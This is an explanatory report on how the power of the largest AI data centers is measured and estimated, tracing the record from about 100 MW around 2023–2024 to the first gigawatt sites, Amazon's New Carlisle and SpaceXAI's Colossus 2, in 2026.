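# The size of the largest AI data centers: from 100 megawatts to a gigawatt, and how far they may grow by 2031

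## What a gigawatt data center is and how its size is measured

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, full of computers that companies use to create and run artificial intelligence systems. The industry usually measures a data center's size by the electrical power it needs, because the power supply largely determines where a company can build. Floor area is a poor guide to computing capacity, and chips differ too much between generations for a simple count of them to be useful. A few years ago the largest AI data centers needed around 100 megawatts. In 2026 the largest passed one gigawatt, ten times as much, and forecasters disagree about how far a single site can grow by the end of 2031.

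A watt measures how fast something uses electricity. A kilowatt is a thousand watts, a megawatt (MW) is a million, and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion, or 1,000 MW. An American home uses about one kilowatt on average over the year, so a steady gigawatt would serve about a million homes, a comparison from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Epoch AI is a research organization that tracks the growth of AI, and much of what the public knows about the size of the largest AI data centers comes from its estimates.

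Most of the electricity goes into the computing hardware. An AI chip, typically a graphics processing unit (GPU) from Nvidia or a custom design such as Google's TPU, performs huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. A server is a computer that combines several of these chips with ordinary processors, memory and networking parts. Servers sit in cabinets called racks. One widely used Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs, stands a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A rack in a data center without AI hardware commonly draws about 10 kilowatts. Air cooling cannot remove the heat from such an AI rack, so a liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and transfers their heat to water. Large cooling machines outside the building then release the heat into the open air.

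Companies use the chips for training, the long computation that produces a model from data, and for inference, running the finished model for users.

What counts as one data center is partly a matter of convention. Epoch AI counts buildings as one AI data center if they are near each other, have the same hardware owner or facility operator, and run hardware specialized for AI. It sets no hard limit on distance, but its rule of thumb is less than 10 km. The buildings do not have to be networked together. Under this definition, which also covers the words "site" and "campus", a company's four halls along one road are one large data center, but they would be four smaller ones if they were 30 km apart.

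### Four quantities that people call "a gigawatt"

*IT power* is the electrical capacity needed for the AI servers, the network equipment that links them, and storage. *Facility power* is IT power plus everything else on the site, mainly cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment. The ratio of facility power to IT power is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE, and a site with no overhead would have a PUE of 1. *Average draw* is the average power a site uses over time, which is below its capacity because chips sit idle and machines go down for maintenance. *Planned capacity* is the power a site should have once its owner completes the construction it has announced or holds permits for, while *operational capacity* is the power the site can already use.

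A data center needs much more power than its GPUs alone. Using specifications for Nvidia's GB200 systems, Epoch AI estimates that a server needs 1.53 times the power of the GPUs inside it, all the IT equipment together needs 1.14 times the power of the servers, and the facility at full load needs 1.4 times the power of the IT equipment. Multiplying these ratios shows that the facility needs about 2.44 times the power of its GPUs. If 1,000 MW enters a site of this kind at full load, about 714 MW reaches the IT equipment, 627 MW reaches the servers, and 410 MW reaches the GPUs.

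Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak ratio of facility capacity to IT capacity of 1.2 for hyperscalers, the companies such as Google and Amazon that run very large clouds, and 1.4 for other owners, unless evidence about a particular site points to another value. An ordinary PUE compares average consumption over a period, and it tends to be lower because cooling needs the most power on hot summer days. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to an older database of chip clusters, gives an average of 1.14 for specialized AI facilities in 2023, against 1.43 for all US data centers. Dividing a site's facility capacity by a yearly average PUE therefore tends to overstate its IT power.

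Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, illustrates these measures. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the AI business of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, owns its hardware. In late November 2026, Epoch AI put the site's IT power at 1,246 MW, the most of any known AI data center. With a PUE of 1.4, facility power comes to about 1,740 MW. The sites that Epoch AI covers typically use 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, which implies an average IT draw of roughly 750 to 1,000 MW for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a ranking from early November, projected that the site would have 1,531 MW of IT power at completion in 2027.

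| Quantity | Colossus 2 | Calculation or basis |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 1,246 MW | Estimate for late November 2026 |
| Facility power | about 1,740 MW | 1,246 × 1.4 |
| Average IT draw | about 750 to 1,000 MW | 60 to 80% of 1,246 |
| Planned IT power | 1,531 MW | Projection for 2027 |
| Planned facility power | about 2,140 MW | 1,531 × 1.4 |

A journalist could therefore describe the same site in the same month as anything from three quarters of a gigawatt to more than two without making an arithmetic error. Trackers do give different figures. Cleanview, a commercial database of energy and data center projects, lists Colossus 2 as an operating site with a capacity of 1,563 MW but does not specify which type of capacity this is. That number is between Epoch AI's figures for current IT power and current facility power, and close to its figure for planned IT power.

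Companies use their own terms for power. In its S-1, the filing that a US company makes before it first sells shares to the public, SpaceX described an initial cluster at Colossus 2 of about 110,000 GB200 processors with "approximately 210 megawatts of compute power." Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) takes "compute power" to mean the servers alone. Multiplying by 1.14 to include the rest of the IT equipment gives 239 MW of IT power, and multiplying that by a PUE of 1.4 gives about 335 MW of facility power for the same cluster.

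Comparing one site's facility power with another's IT power can distort a ranking. The second-largest site by IT power is New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic, with 1,037 MW. At the default ratio of 1.2 for Amazon, its facility power is 1,244 MW, within 2 MW of the IT power of Colossus 2. Epoch AI has also changed its headline measure, from facility power in November 2025 to IT power in its 2026 rankings. Its explainer for the 2025 launch lists Microsoft's planned Fairwater site at 3.3 GW, while the November 2026 ranking lists Fairwater Wisconsin at 2,263 MW. Under Epoch AI's two default ratios, 2,263 MW of IT power corresponds to between 2.7 and 3.2 GW of facility power, so the change of measure probably explains much of the apparent decrease.

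The comparison with a million homes can also mislead, because the figure for homes is their average power use, while the figure for a data center is usually its capacity. A site with one gigawatt of facility power that runs at 60 to 80% of capacity uses as much electricity as 600,000 to 800,000 homes.

Planned capacity is the least reliable of the four, because owners change their minds. The developer Crusoe cut its Goodnight data center in Texas from seven planned buildings to perhaps three or four. Epoch AI includes a planned site only after construction has started, and only if completion looks likely, so in practice it covers only the next two or three years. Other analysts include more, and a company's total can vary widely depending on which plans are counted. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, reported that SpaceX expected to have about 13 GW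 in 2027 across all its sites. They had identified more than 9 GW of that themselves, and 3.6 GW was under construction.

Megawatts also do not measure how much computing a site can do, since some chips do more computing per watt than others. Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. It multiplies the number of chips at a site by each chip's maximum speed in eight-bit arithmetic (a low-precision format common in training), then divides by the H100's speed, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Nvidia's data sheets normally list twice the usable speed because they assume the chip can skip certain zeros, which most training runs do not allow, so Epoch AI halves those values first.

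Sites can rank differently on the two measures. New Carlisle has more IT power than Stargate Abilene, the Texas site that OpenAI uses (1,037 MW against 824 MW), but Abilene has more computing capacity, with about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents against 818,000. Abilene has about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt and New Carlisle about 790, probably because Abilene uses Nvidia chips while Amazon deploys its own Trainium chips at New Carlisle. Colossus 2 ranks first on both measures, with 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. All of these are peak figures, and real workloads fall short of them.

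### How Epoch AI estimates a site it cannot enter

Owners disclose little and irregularly, so Epoch AI bases most of its estimates on outside evidence. Its analysts start with a lead from a news story, a company announcement, a social media post or someone else's database. The lead often gives only a county. They then search satellite images for features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory: banks of cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, a row of diesel backup generators, and an electrical substation. In Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large area of newly cleared land and recognized the design of the buildings from an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

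Once the analysts have the location, they follow construction over time. The European satellite Sentinel-2 supplies free, frequent images that are too coarse for detail but show when builders clear the land and put on roofs. They buy sharper images to see the cooling equipment, ideally with pixels of 30 cm or less, so that they can count individual fans.

Those fans carry most of the weight in the estimate. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so a site can run only as much hardware as it can cool. The analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units, and measure such features as the number and diameter of the fans. A statistical model, which they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, then gives the heat that each unit can remove. From there the arithmetic is short:

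IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The "cooling overhead" in the first formula corrects for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment also has to remove. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building listed a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to almost exactly the same capacity under standard industry conversions.

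Permit applications can also be used to estimate a data center's power. Diesel generators pollute, so a data center normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application lists the number and size of its generators. Owners often install enough generators to run the whole site at peak, in which case the generators' combined capacity roughly equals the facility's power. This estimate is becoming less reliable at the largest sites, where backup capacity is increasingly well below peak power. Applications for gas turbines can contain far more information, including blueprints and the number of planned buildings.

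Where the number and type of chips are known, from a filing or a public statement, Epoch AI prefers to start there:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

It considers this method more trustworthy than counting fans, though the data are harder to get. For most sites, the analysts work in the opposite direction. They estimate IT power, guess the type of chip from what the owner was acquiring about a quarter earlier, and then calculate the number of chips. Computing figures for these sites therefore include errors from both the power estimate and the guess about the chip.

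Epoch AI had several sources of evidence for the power capacity of Colossus 2 in June 2026. SpaceX's filing implied at least 830 MW of server power, and therefore 946 MW of IT power. The cooling equipment in the images could support about 850 MW, and the gas turbines that feed the site could support about 900 MW. Epoch AI published the 946 MW figure. For Abilene, it had six separate indications of facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and chose 147 MW.

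Agreement that close is not typical. Epoch AI estimates that about 80% of its IT power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. (This factor is unrelated to the PUE of 1.4.) For Colossus 2, that margin gives a range of about 890 to 1,740 MW, so based on the general error rate alone, the site may not have a full gigawatt of IT power. SpaceX's own numbers reduce the uncertainty about the 946 MW in place by June, but they help less with what the company has added since.

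The cooling model on its own is less precise. Based on product specifications, it could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, depending on how an operator runs the equipment. Its results have been between 77% and 118% of reference values, such as estimates from chip counts. That range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI used the same reference data to help tune it. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. The analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, an impossible figure for a building of that size. The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans when seen from above.

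By early December 2026, Epoch AI's database held 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. Most are in the United States, including 15 in Texas. Epoch AI estimates that these sites hold 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30 to 79%, so the database may well miss more capacity than it includes. Much of the rest could be in smaller data centers, since Epoch AI generally looks for sites that opened in 2024 or later and will reach about 100 MW of IT power when complete. A gigawatt campus is much harder to overlook than a small one, but the publication of permits varies greatly by country, so "the largest AI data center" always means the largest one that outsiders have found and measured.

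### Why a data center is not a training cluster

A training cluster is a set of chips with a network fast enough for all of them to work on one training run. It may fill a data center or only part of one. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* makes a similar distinction. It defines a GPU cluster as a large quantity of AI chips on one continuous campus, and only some clusters have the high-bandwidth links that make them an "AI supercomputer." A large site may not have such links. A developer can also spread one run over several sites, so that no single site's capacity limits the size of the run.

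SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, were using Colossus 2 in August 2026. Wccftech reported that another AI company, Reflection, had agreed to pay $150 million a month from July to use Nvidia chips there. SpaceX told investors in its S-1 that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 2 and its older sister site, Colossus, according to a passage reproduced in Willison (2026). Either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, so the division of the chips could change within a few months. According to the same passage, SpaceX was also training its own next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2.

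Even a single company rarely uses its whole share of a data center for one job. Musk announced on April 8, 2026 that seven models were being trained at Colossus 2 at once, according to Basenor's *SpaceXAI Colossus 2 Is Training 7 AI Models at Once*. They ranged from an image generator to a language model with ten trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Epoch AI put the site's IT power at 490 MW that week. If the seven runs used every chip there, they averaged 70 MW each, though the largest models presumably used much more than the smallest.

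Outsiders can rarely make even that rough division. The chip owner, the facility operator and the user are often three different companies. At Abilene, Oracle owns the chips, Crusoe developed the campus, and OpenAI uses the chips for its computing. Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to the database's fields, shows a named user for 71 of 96 sites, though it marks some of these users as likely or speculative. The share of a site that each user gets is often secret.

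## When AI data centers first passed 100 megawatts

The largest AI data center probably passed 100 MW in 2023, although the earliest direct estimate of a site above that level is for August 2024. The first training cluster to pass 100 MW was probably Colossus 1 in Memphis, in September 2024. Both crossing dates are uncertain because outside researchers began to track AI sites closely only when the largest were already well above 100 MW.

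### The leading systems from 2019 to early 2025

The most complete public data for the early years cover individual computer systems, which may fill only part of a site. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 501 systems from the start of 2019 to February 2025. It counts a system as an AI supercomputer if it stood on one continuous campus, used chips suited to training AI models and, when it opened, had at least 1% of the performance of the best existing AI supercomputer. The researchers found the systems through web searches, company announcements, lists of notable AI models and the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers that relies on voluntary submissions.

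The growth estimates come from the 57 systems that ranked among the world's top ten when they opened. The performance of these systems grew 2.5 times a year, doubling every nine months, because the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew about 1.6 times a year. Power needs grew more slowly, by 2.0 times a year (90% confidence interval 1.6 to 2.2), because newer chips do more computing per watt. An updated analysis by Epoch AI put the growth in power at 1.9 times a year, a doubling every 13 months.

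Many owners had not published a power figure, so the researchers often had to calculate one:

Power = maximum power per chip × number of chips × 1.82 × PUE

The factor of 1.82 covers processors, networking and other hardware around the chips, and comes from the specifications of one Nvidia server. The first phase of Colossus 1 had 100,000 chips at 700 watts each and a PUE of about 1.12, so the formula gives 143 MW, compared with the reported 150 MW. Epoch AI found that calculated and reported figures matched closely across all systems that had both. The formula includes cooling, so it gives the power of the whole facility, but some reported figures may cover only the computing hardware.

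| System | Owner | Date | AI chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | US Department of Energy | Leader in January 2019 | 27,648 | 13 MW |
| GPT-4 cluster | Microsoft | April 2022 | 25,000 | 21 MW |
| Frontier | US Department of Energy | May 2022 | 37,632 | 40 MW |
| Azure Eagle | Microsoft | November 2023 | 14,400 | 21 MW |
| GenAI (each of two clusters) | Meta | March 2024 | 24,576 | 35 MW |
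| Colossus 1, first phase | SpaceXAI | September 2024 | 100,000 | 150 MW |
| Goodyear | Microsoft | October 2024 | 100,000 | 143 MW |
| Colossus 1, second phase | SpaceXAI | February 2025 | 200,000 | 280 MW |

Summit and Frontier are government machines for scientific research. Companies owned about 40% of the computing capacity in the dataset in 2019 and about 80% in 2025.

The top ten systems as a group doubled in power every year, but the largest system grew much less evenly. A smooth growth rate is therefore a poor guide to when the largest system passed a particular threshold. Its power rose from 13 MW in January 2019 to 35 MW in March 2024, or one doubling every three and a half years, and then rose eightfold in 11 months. If Summit's 13 MW had doubled every year, the largest system would have reached 100 MW around the end of 2021, almost three years before Colossus 1 opened.

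The dataset also has large gaps. Pilz and colleagues estimate that it covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, including about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. Coverage is higher for the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs, about half of which are included. They conclude that the first systems passed 100 MW in 2024, but the true date is earlier if the dataset is missing a system that passed 100 MW before then.

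### Colossus 1 and its rival in Arizona

SpaceXAI built Colossus 1 in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 35 MW of IT power on August 11 and 139 MW on September 2, when Musk announced that the cluster had come online over the weekend. All 100,000 of its liquid-cooled Nvidia H100 chips were on a single high-speed network, so Colossus 1 is the clearest early case of both a data center and a training cluster above 100 MW. The local grid could not supply enough power, so the company brought in mobile generators.

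It then added 50,000 more H100s and 50,000 of the newer H200s. All 200,000 chips were running by February 17, 2025, and some evidence suggests they were running as early as December 2024. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost about $7 billion and has more than 50 times the performance of Summit.

Epoch AI's two datasets give similar power figures for this second phase only by coincidence. The older dataset's 280 MW includes cooling, while the newer one's 278 MW is IT power alone and assumes more power per chip. At the default ratio of 1.4, the newer figure would correspond to about 390 MW of facility power.

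A Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, which OpenAI uses, may have passed 100 MW before Colossus 1 did. The older dataset lists 100,000 H100s there in October 2024, with a note that about 75,000 were probably available by the middle of the year. By the formula above, 75,000 would need about 107 MW. But the evidence is weak. It rests largely on an estimate of 48 MW per building by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and data center industries, and on satellite images that showed five finished buildings in December 2024, though finished buildings can be empty. Epoch AI's newer database lists only 81 MW of IT power at Goodyear in January 2025, or about 97 MW of facility power at the default hyperscaler ratio of 1.2. By that estimate, the site had not passed 100 MW by either measure when Colossus 1 opened.

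### Why a whole site probably passed 100 MW earlier

The largest data center does not necessarily hold the largest training cluster. Epoch AI's series of the largest AI data centers begins on August 3, 2024, a month before Colossus 1 came online, with Google's campus in Papillion, Nebraska. That campus had 237 MW of IT power, more than twice the 100 MW threshold.

Papillion may have passed 100 MW only a few months earlier. The database lists it at 79 MW in both January 2023 and February 2024. Since 237 MW is exactly three times that, Google may have brought two more buildings of the same size into use over the following months. The first of these would have taken the site past 100 MW.

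No other site in the database is above 95 MW before August 2024, but several are close. Project Osmium, a Microsoft site that OpenAI uses, reached 95 MW in June 2023. A site in Richmond, Virginia, owned by the developer QTS reached 94 MW in June 2024, and Google had sites at 81 MW in Storey County, Nevada, and 87 MW in Bristow, Virginia. These estimates put the first crossing in 2024, but they are close enough to 100 MW that it could have happened earlier. Epoch AI's usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4, gives a range of 68 to 133 MW for Osmium. If the errors are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 40% chance that Osmium had more than 100 MW of IT power in June 2023. The other sites increase the chance that at least one site passed 100 MW before Papillion.

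Osmium's facility power passed 100 MW even on the central estimate, since 95 MW of IT power corresponds to 114 MW at the facility-to-IT ratio of 1.2. Using facility power instead of IT power therefore changes the date of the first documented crossing by about a year.

Projecting the later trend backward from Papillion gives a similar answer:

Months before August 2024 = doubling time × log₂(237 ÷ 100) ≈ doubling time × 1.24

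If the power of the largest site doubled every 10 months, the rate Epoch AI fitted to the record-holders since mid-2024, it passed 100 MW of IT power about 12 months earlier, in July 2023. If it doubled every 13 months, like that of the leading supercomputers, it passed 100 MW about 16 months earlier, in March 2023. Both dates are extrapolations, not observations, and the starting point is also uncertain. An error of a factor of 1.4 in Papillion's power would move the result by five or six months, and Epoch AI expects its own dates to be off by up to six months in most cases and by more in some.

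The projection roughly matches the largest site documented in the database for 2022 and 2023, but is too low for early 2021. For mid-2023 it gives about 100 MW, and the largest documented site, Osmium, had 95 MW. For August 2022 it gives 45 to 66 MW, and Osmium, again the largest, had 48 MW. For January 2021 it gives only 12 to 24 MW, while Osmium already had an estimated 48 MW. The size of the largest data center probably grew more slowly between 2021 and 2023 than it did later, so it would be unwise to extend the trend back beyond 2022.

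SemiAnalysis put the Papillion campus higher, at more than 250 MW, in a September 2024 passage quoted in Epoch AI's older dataset. It also put Google's total capacity around Omaha and Council Bluffs at over 500 MW in 2023, with "a large portion" of it for Google's TPUs. If Papillion had most of its 250 MW in 2023, it passed 100 MW well before February 2024, when the newer database still lists it at 79 MW. The passage does not give the capacity in use at Papillion separately, or the share of it used for TPUs.

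That share matters because Google also runs ordinary services, such as search and storage, in its data centers. A campus can exceed 100 MW as a conventional data center for years before its AI hardware alone needs that much. As owners replace ordinary servers with AI chips, the site can become a large AI data center without any new construction visible in satellite images.

The date remains uncertain mainly because of Google. It had several of the largest sites in 2023 and 2024, but it uses TPUs mostly in its own data centers and, as Pilz and colleagues note, publishes very little about where they are. One Google system in their data, a cluster of 32,768 TPUs in Oklahoma, needed only about 12 MW in 2022, so it would not have led anyone to expect 237 MW at a single Google site two years later.

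The newer database does not fill the gap, because Epoch AI considers it likely to include the largest data center only for 2024 and later. It includes some older sites, perhaps because they were still growing, but it could easily be missing a site that was large in 2022 and then stopped expanding.

### The record-holders to the end of 2025

From August 2024 the record is much better. The table combines two series, Epoch AI's records for IT power and for computing capacity.

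| Date | Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 237 MW | 80,000 | Both |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 139 MW | 100,000 | Computing |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 278 MW | 200,000 | Both |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 398 MW | 300,000 | Both |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 321 MW | 370,000 | Computing |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 626 MW | 470,000 | Both |

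Colossus 1 took the computing record from Papillion with about 60% as much power, and Fairwater Atlanta later took it from New Carlisle with about 80% as much. Both new leaders had chips that did more computing per watt.

The record is also a poor guide to the size of a typical large site. In December 2025, Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana had nearly twice the IT power of the next largest sites, Colossus 1 and Google's campus in New Albany, Ohio, which had about 340 MW each. New Carlisle had no operating capacity in early May of that year, so one company can set the industry record by building quickly in one place.

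Epoch AI fitted an exponential curve to six power records, the four in the table and two from 2026, and found growth of 2.3 times a year, a doubling every 10 months. For computing capacity, it fitted ten points and found growth of 3.3 times a year, a doubling every seven months. These rates imply that computing per watt at the largest sites improved by about 1.4 times a year, close to the 1.34 times that Pilz and colleagues found for leading supercomputers over a longer period.

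Six data points are too few to determine a growth rate precisely. The 90% confidence interval for the doubling time of power runs from 8 to 13 months, and it does not allow for errors in the estimates. Epoch AI therefore repeated the fit 10,000 times with random errors in the dates and power figures. In most results, power grew by a factor of 1.5 to 2.9 a year, doubling about every 8 to 20 months. The slow end is somewhat too slow, because random errors in the dates tend to flatten the curve. A similar exercise for computing capacity gave growth by a factor of 2.3 to 5.1 a year, doubling about every 5 to 10 months.

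The points are also not independent. A series of records can only rise, and in two of the six power records New Carlisle broke its own previous record. The doubling time also depends on where the series stops. A curve fitted to only the four power records up to December 2025 gives a doubling time of nearly 12 months, and adding the two records from 2026 shortens it to 10.

The largest site's power grew about 2.6-fold between August 2024 and December 2025, but the data do not show that growth had sped up since the years that Pilz and colleagues studied. The confidence intervals of the two power trends overlap, and the trends measure different things, since one covers the ten leading supercomputers and the other a single site. Yet the difference between the two doubling times becomes very large in a long forecast. Over five years, power that doubles every 10 months grows 64-fold, while power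 that doubles every 13 months grows about 25-fold.

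## Which site first reached one gigawatt

Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana was probably the first AI data center to reach a gigawatt of facility power, in March 2026. It is unclear whether New Carlisle or Colossus 2 was first to reach a gigawatt of IT power, the stricter measure. Epoch AI's central estimates are that both did so between mid-June and late October 2026. Elon Musk had claimed in January that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt, but the site had only about a quarter of a gigawatt of IT power at the time.

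### Musk's announcement in January 2026

On January 17, Musk wrote on X that Colossus 2 was operational, was the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world," and would grow to 1.5 GW in April. Two days later, Epoch AI replied that the site did not have enough cooling to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter. *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, a Tom's Hardware article on the dispute, put the cooling capacity at about 350 MW. Epoch AI expected the site to reach a gigawatt in May.

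A satellite image from January 13 supports the reply. It shows one new array of large cooling fans almost complete and two more under construction. Epoch AI therefore counted only the first cluster of about 110,000 chips as operational. This gave 239 MW of IT power, or 335 MW of facility power, which is close to the cooling figure.

Musk's figure of one gigawatt roughly matches the power needed by the 550,000-chip machine his company was planning. SpaceX's S-1 filing implies 1.9 kilowatts of server power per chip, so the servers alone would need about 1,050 MW. But the site had only about 440,000 chips in June, according to the filing's figures for its first three phases. If the chips added since then are similar, the site passed 550,000 between June and late October.

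The claim would still be wrong if it included the company's older Memphis site. Some accounts treat the two sites as one. *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, by measuredai, describes a single three-building cluster on the border of Tennessee and Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* treats the older site as separate and gives it 340 MW of IT power in June 2026. The site's computing capacity was about the same in February, so it probably had similar power in January. Together the two sites would then have had about 580 MW of IT power, or 810 MW of facility power.

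### How the two sites grew

The table lists Epoch AI's estimates for both sites by date. Facility power is IT power multiplied by 1.2 for New Carlisle and 1.4 for Colossus 2, except in the last row, which gives Epoch AI's own figure.

| Date | Site | IT power | Facility power | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 23, 2025 | New Carlisle | 398 MW | 478 MW | Roofs of Buildings 1–7 complete for over five months |
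| October 19, 2025 | Colossus 2 | 239 MW | 335 MW | S-1 filing, cooling equipment, connected turbines |
| December 23, 2025 | New Carlisle | 626 MW | 751 MW | Generators and roof chimneys complete on Buildings 8–11 |
| March 23, 2026 | New Carlisle | 910 MW | 1,092 MW | Time that earlier buildings took |
| April 6, 2026 | Colossus 2 | 490 MW | 686 MW | First large cooling array complete, S-1 filing |
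| June 15, 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,324 MW | S-1 filing, cooling equipment, turbines |
| October 19, 2026 | New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,244 MW | Rule of thumb based on roof completion |
| October 28, 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | about 1,680 MW | Satellite image with three buildings in operation |

New Carlisle's power rises in steps as a series of similar buildings opens, and each of the first 16 adds about 57 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* begins its timeline in February 2024, when Amazon started clearing land. Amazon has confirmed only one of the later steps, when the chief executive of its cloud business said in October 2025 that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. That number fits the first seven buildings.

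Whether the site reached one gigawatt in March 2026 depends on Buildings 12–16. One gigawatt of facility power corresponds to 833 MW of IT power if the facility uses 1.2 times as much power as its IT equipment, so any four of these five buildings would have been enough. A few of their generators still looked incomplete on February 9. Epoch AI inferred the March 23 date from about how long earlier buildings had taken to open from a similar stage, not from seeing machines running.

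The ratio of 1.2 is also uncertain. If the true ratio is below 1.10, 910 MW of IT power means slightly less than a gigawatt of facility power, and New Carlisle reaches one gigawatt only when its next buildings open. A ratio that low is possible because the site cools its servers directly with outside air and has none of the large external cooling equipment found at other sites.

New Carlisle needed both Buildings 17 and 18 to reach a gigawatt of IT power, since one alone would have brought it to only about 974 MW. Epoch AI normally assumes that a building starts operating about five months after its roof is complete, which allows time to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. The two roofs were nearly done on December 23, 2025, so the analysts allowed one month to finish them plus the usual five, and estimated late June 2026. But an image from June 3 showed unfinished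 generators and cooling units around the buildings, so they added four months, which moved the estimate to October 19.

The latest high-resolution image on Epoch AI's page for the site is from June 3, so the October date is a projection. The site's history suggests that this date may be slightly too late. Building 16 started operating about six months after an image showed its roof complete, and Building 11 took at most seven and a half months. If Buildings 17 and 18 took as long, they would start operating between late July and early September. However, the dates for the older buildings are also partly estimates, and the unfinished equipment in June makes a July start doubtful.

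Colossus 2 grew faster than New Carlisle, taking about 15 months rather than 25 to go from land clearing to a first estimate above a gigawatt of facility power. SpaceXAI began clearing land next to an existing building in February 2025, and by September it had installed 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW. SpaceX says in its S-1 that it brought the first cluster online in 91 days, compared with an industry norm of about two years for a new 100 MW data center. Satellite images show almost eight months between land clearing and operation, so the company presumably counts from a later start.

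SpaceX's May filing is the best evidence for the site's power in the first half of 2026, but it includes hardware that was still only planned at the time. It lists two clusters of 110,000 chips each and a "next phase of expansion" that would add at least 220,000 chips and over 400 MW of server power. Epoch AI counts that phase as complete by June 15 because the cooling equipment and turbines visible by then could support roughly that much hardware.

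If facility power is 1.4 times IT power, Colossus 2 needed 714 MW of IT power to reach a gigawatt of facility power. If its capacity rose evenly between April 6 and June 15, it reached that level around May 10, and the forecast Epoch AI made in January was about right. But companies often switch on chips in large blocks, so Colossus 2 could have reached a gigawatt at any time in those ten weeks.

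The date when Colossus 2 reached a gigawatt of IT power is harder to determine. The site had 946 MW on June 15 and 1,246 MW on October 28. If capacity grew steadily, the site passed a gigawatt in early July, more than three months before New Carlisle's October date. But the roof of its third building was only half complete in mid-June. If most of the new capacity is in that building, Colossus 2 probably passed a gigawatt near the end of the period, around the same time as New Carlisle.

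In Epoch AI's November 6 ranking, New Carlisle was still first and Colossus 2 was listed at 946 MW. The later estimate of 1,246 MW for Colossus 2 is based on the October 28 image, which means New Carlisle's autumn lead lasted nine days at most.

On December 6, Musk replied to a post with the 1,246 MW figure, writing that Colossus 2 "will be ~double that number within ~30 days." Winer (2026) points out in *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI* that this would mean about 2.5 GW, while Epoch AI projects 1,776 MW for the first quarter of 2027. The company is adding two buildings, Gun Range and Spam, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and ServerNews reported in *Spam и Gun Range* (2026) that they were due by the end of the year. Musk also said in late November that a new grid connection would supply almost a gigawatt more. Voltgrid News, in *SpaceX Colossus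 2* (2026), found only one approval from the Tennessee Valley Authority, the local federal utility, and it was for more than 100 MW. Given the January announcement, Epoch AI's projection is the safer guide.

### How far the dates and the order could move

Epoch AI's usual margin of error is a factor of 1.4, which could shift the date New Carlisle reached one gigawatt by many months. If Epoch's power estimate for the campus is too low by that factor, the campus passed a gigawatt of facility power by December 2025, when only 11 buildings were running. If the estimate is too high by that factor, facility power is about 890 MW and the campus has not yet reached a gigawatt.

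The range of possible dates for Colossus 2 is narrower because the site grew so quickly. If its actual power was 1.4 times the estimate, it would have passed a gigawatt of facility power soon after April 6. If the estimate was 1.4 times the actual power, the site was still just short of a gigawatt on June 15 but had passed it by October 28.

New Carlisle could reach one gigawatt of IT power between March 2026 and March 2028, when Epoch AI expects the next phase of the campus (14 buildings). For Colossus 2, the range starts between April and June 2026 and ends in early 2027.

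These extremes imply rough odds if the errors are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. Taking the ratio of 1.2 as given, New Carlisle had about a 63% chance of having a gigawatt of facility power in March. If it did, it was almost certainly first, because Colossus 2 was far below that level in early April. By the end of October, New Carlisle had about a 55% chance of having a gigawatt of IT power, and Colossus 2 had about an 80% chance. The chance that at least one site had that much IT power by then is about 90% if their errors are independent, and lower if Epoch AI's method is wrong in the same direction for both. Colossus 2 has about a 70% chance of being the larger site.

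The odds are probably somewhat better than that for Colossus 2, because SpaceX's own chip counts support most of the site's total. New Carlisle's figure relies more on the assumption that the later buildings resemble the first seven.

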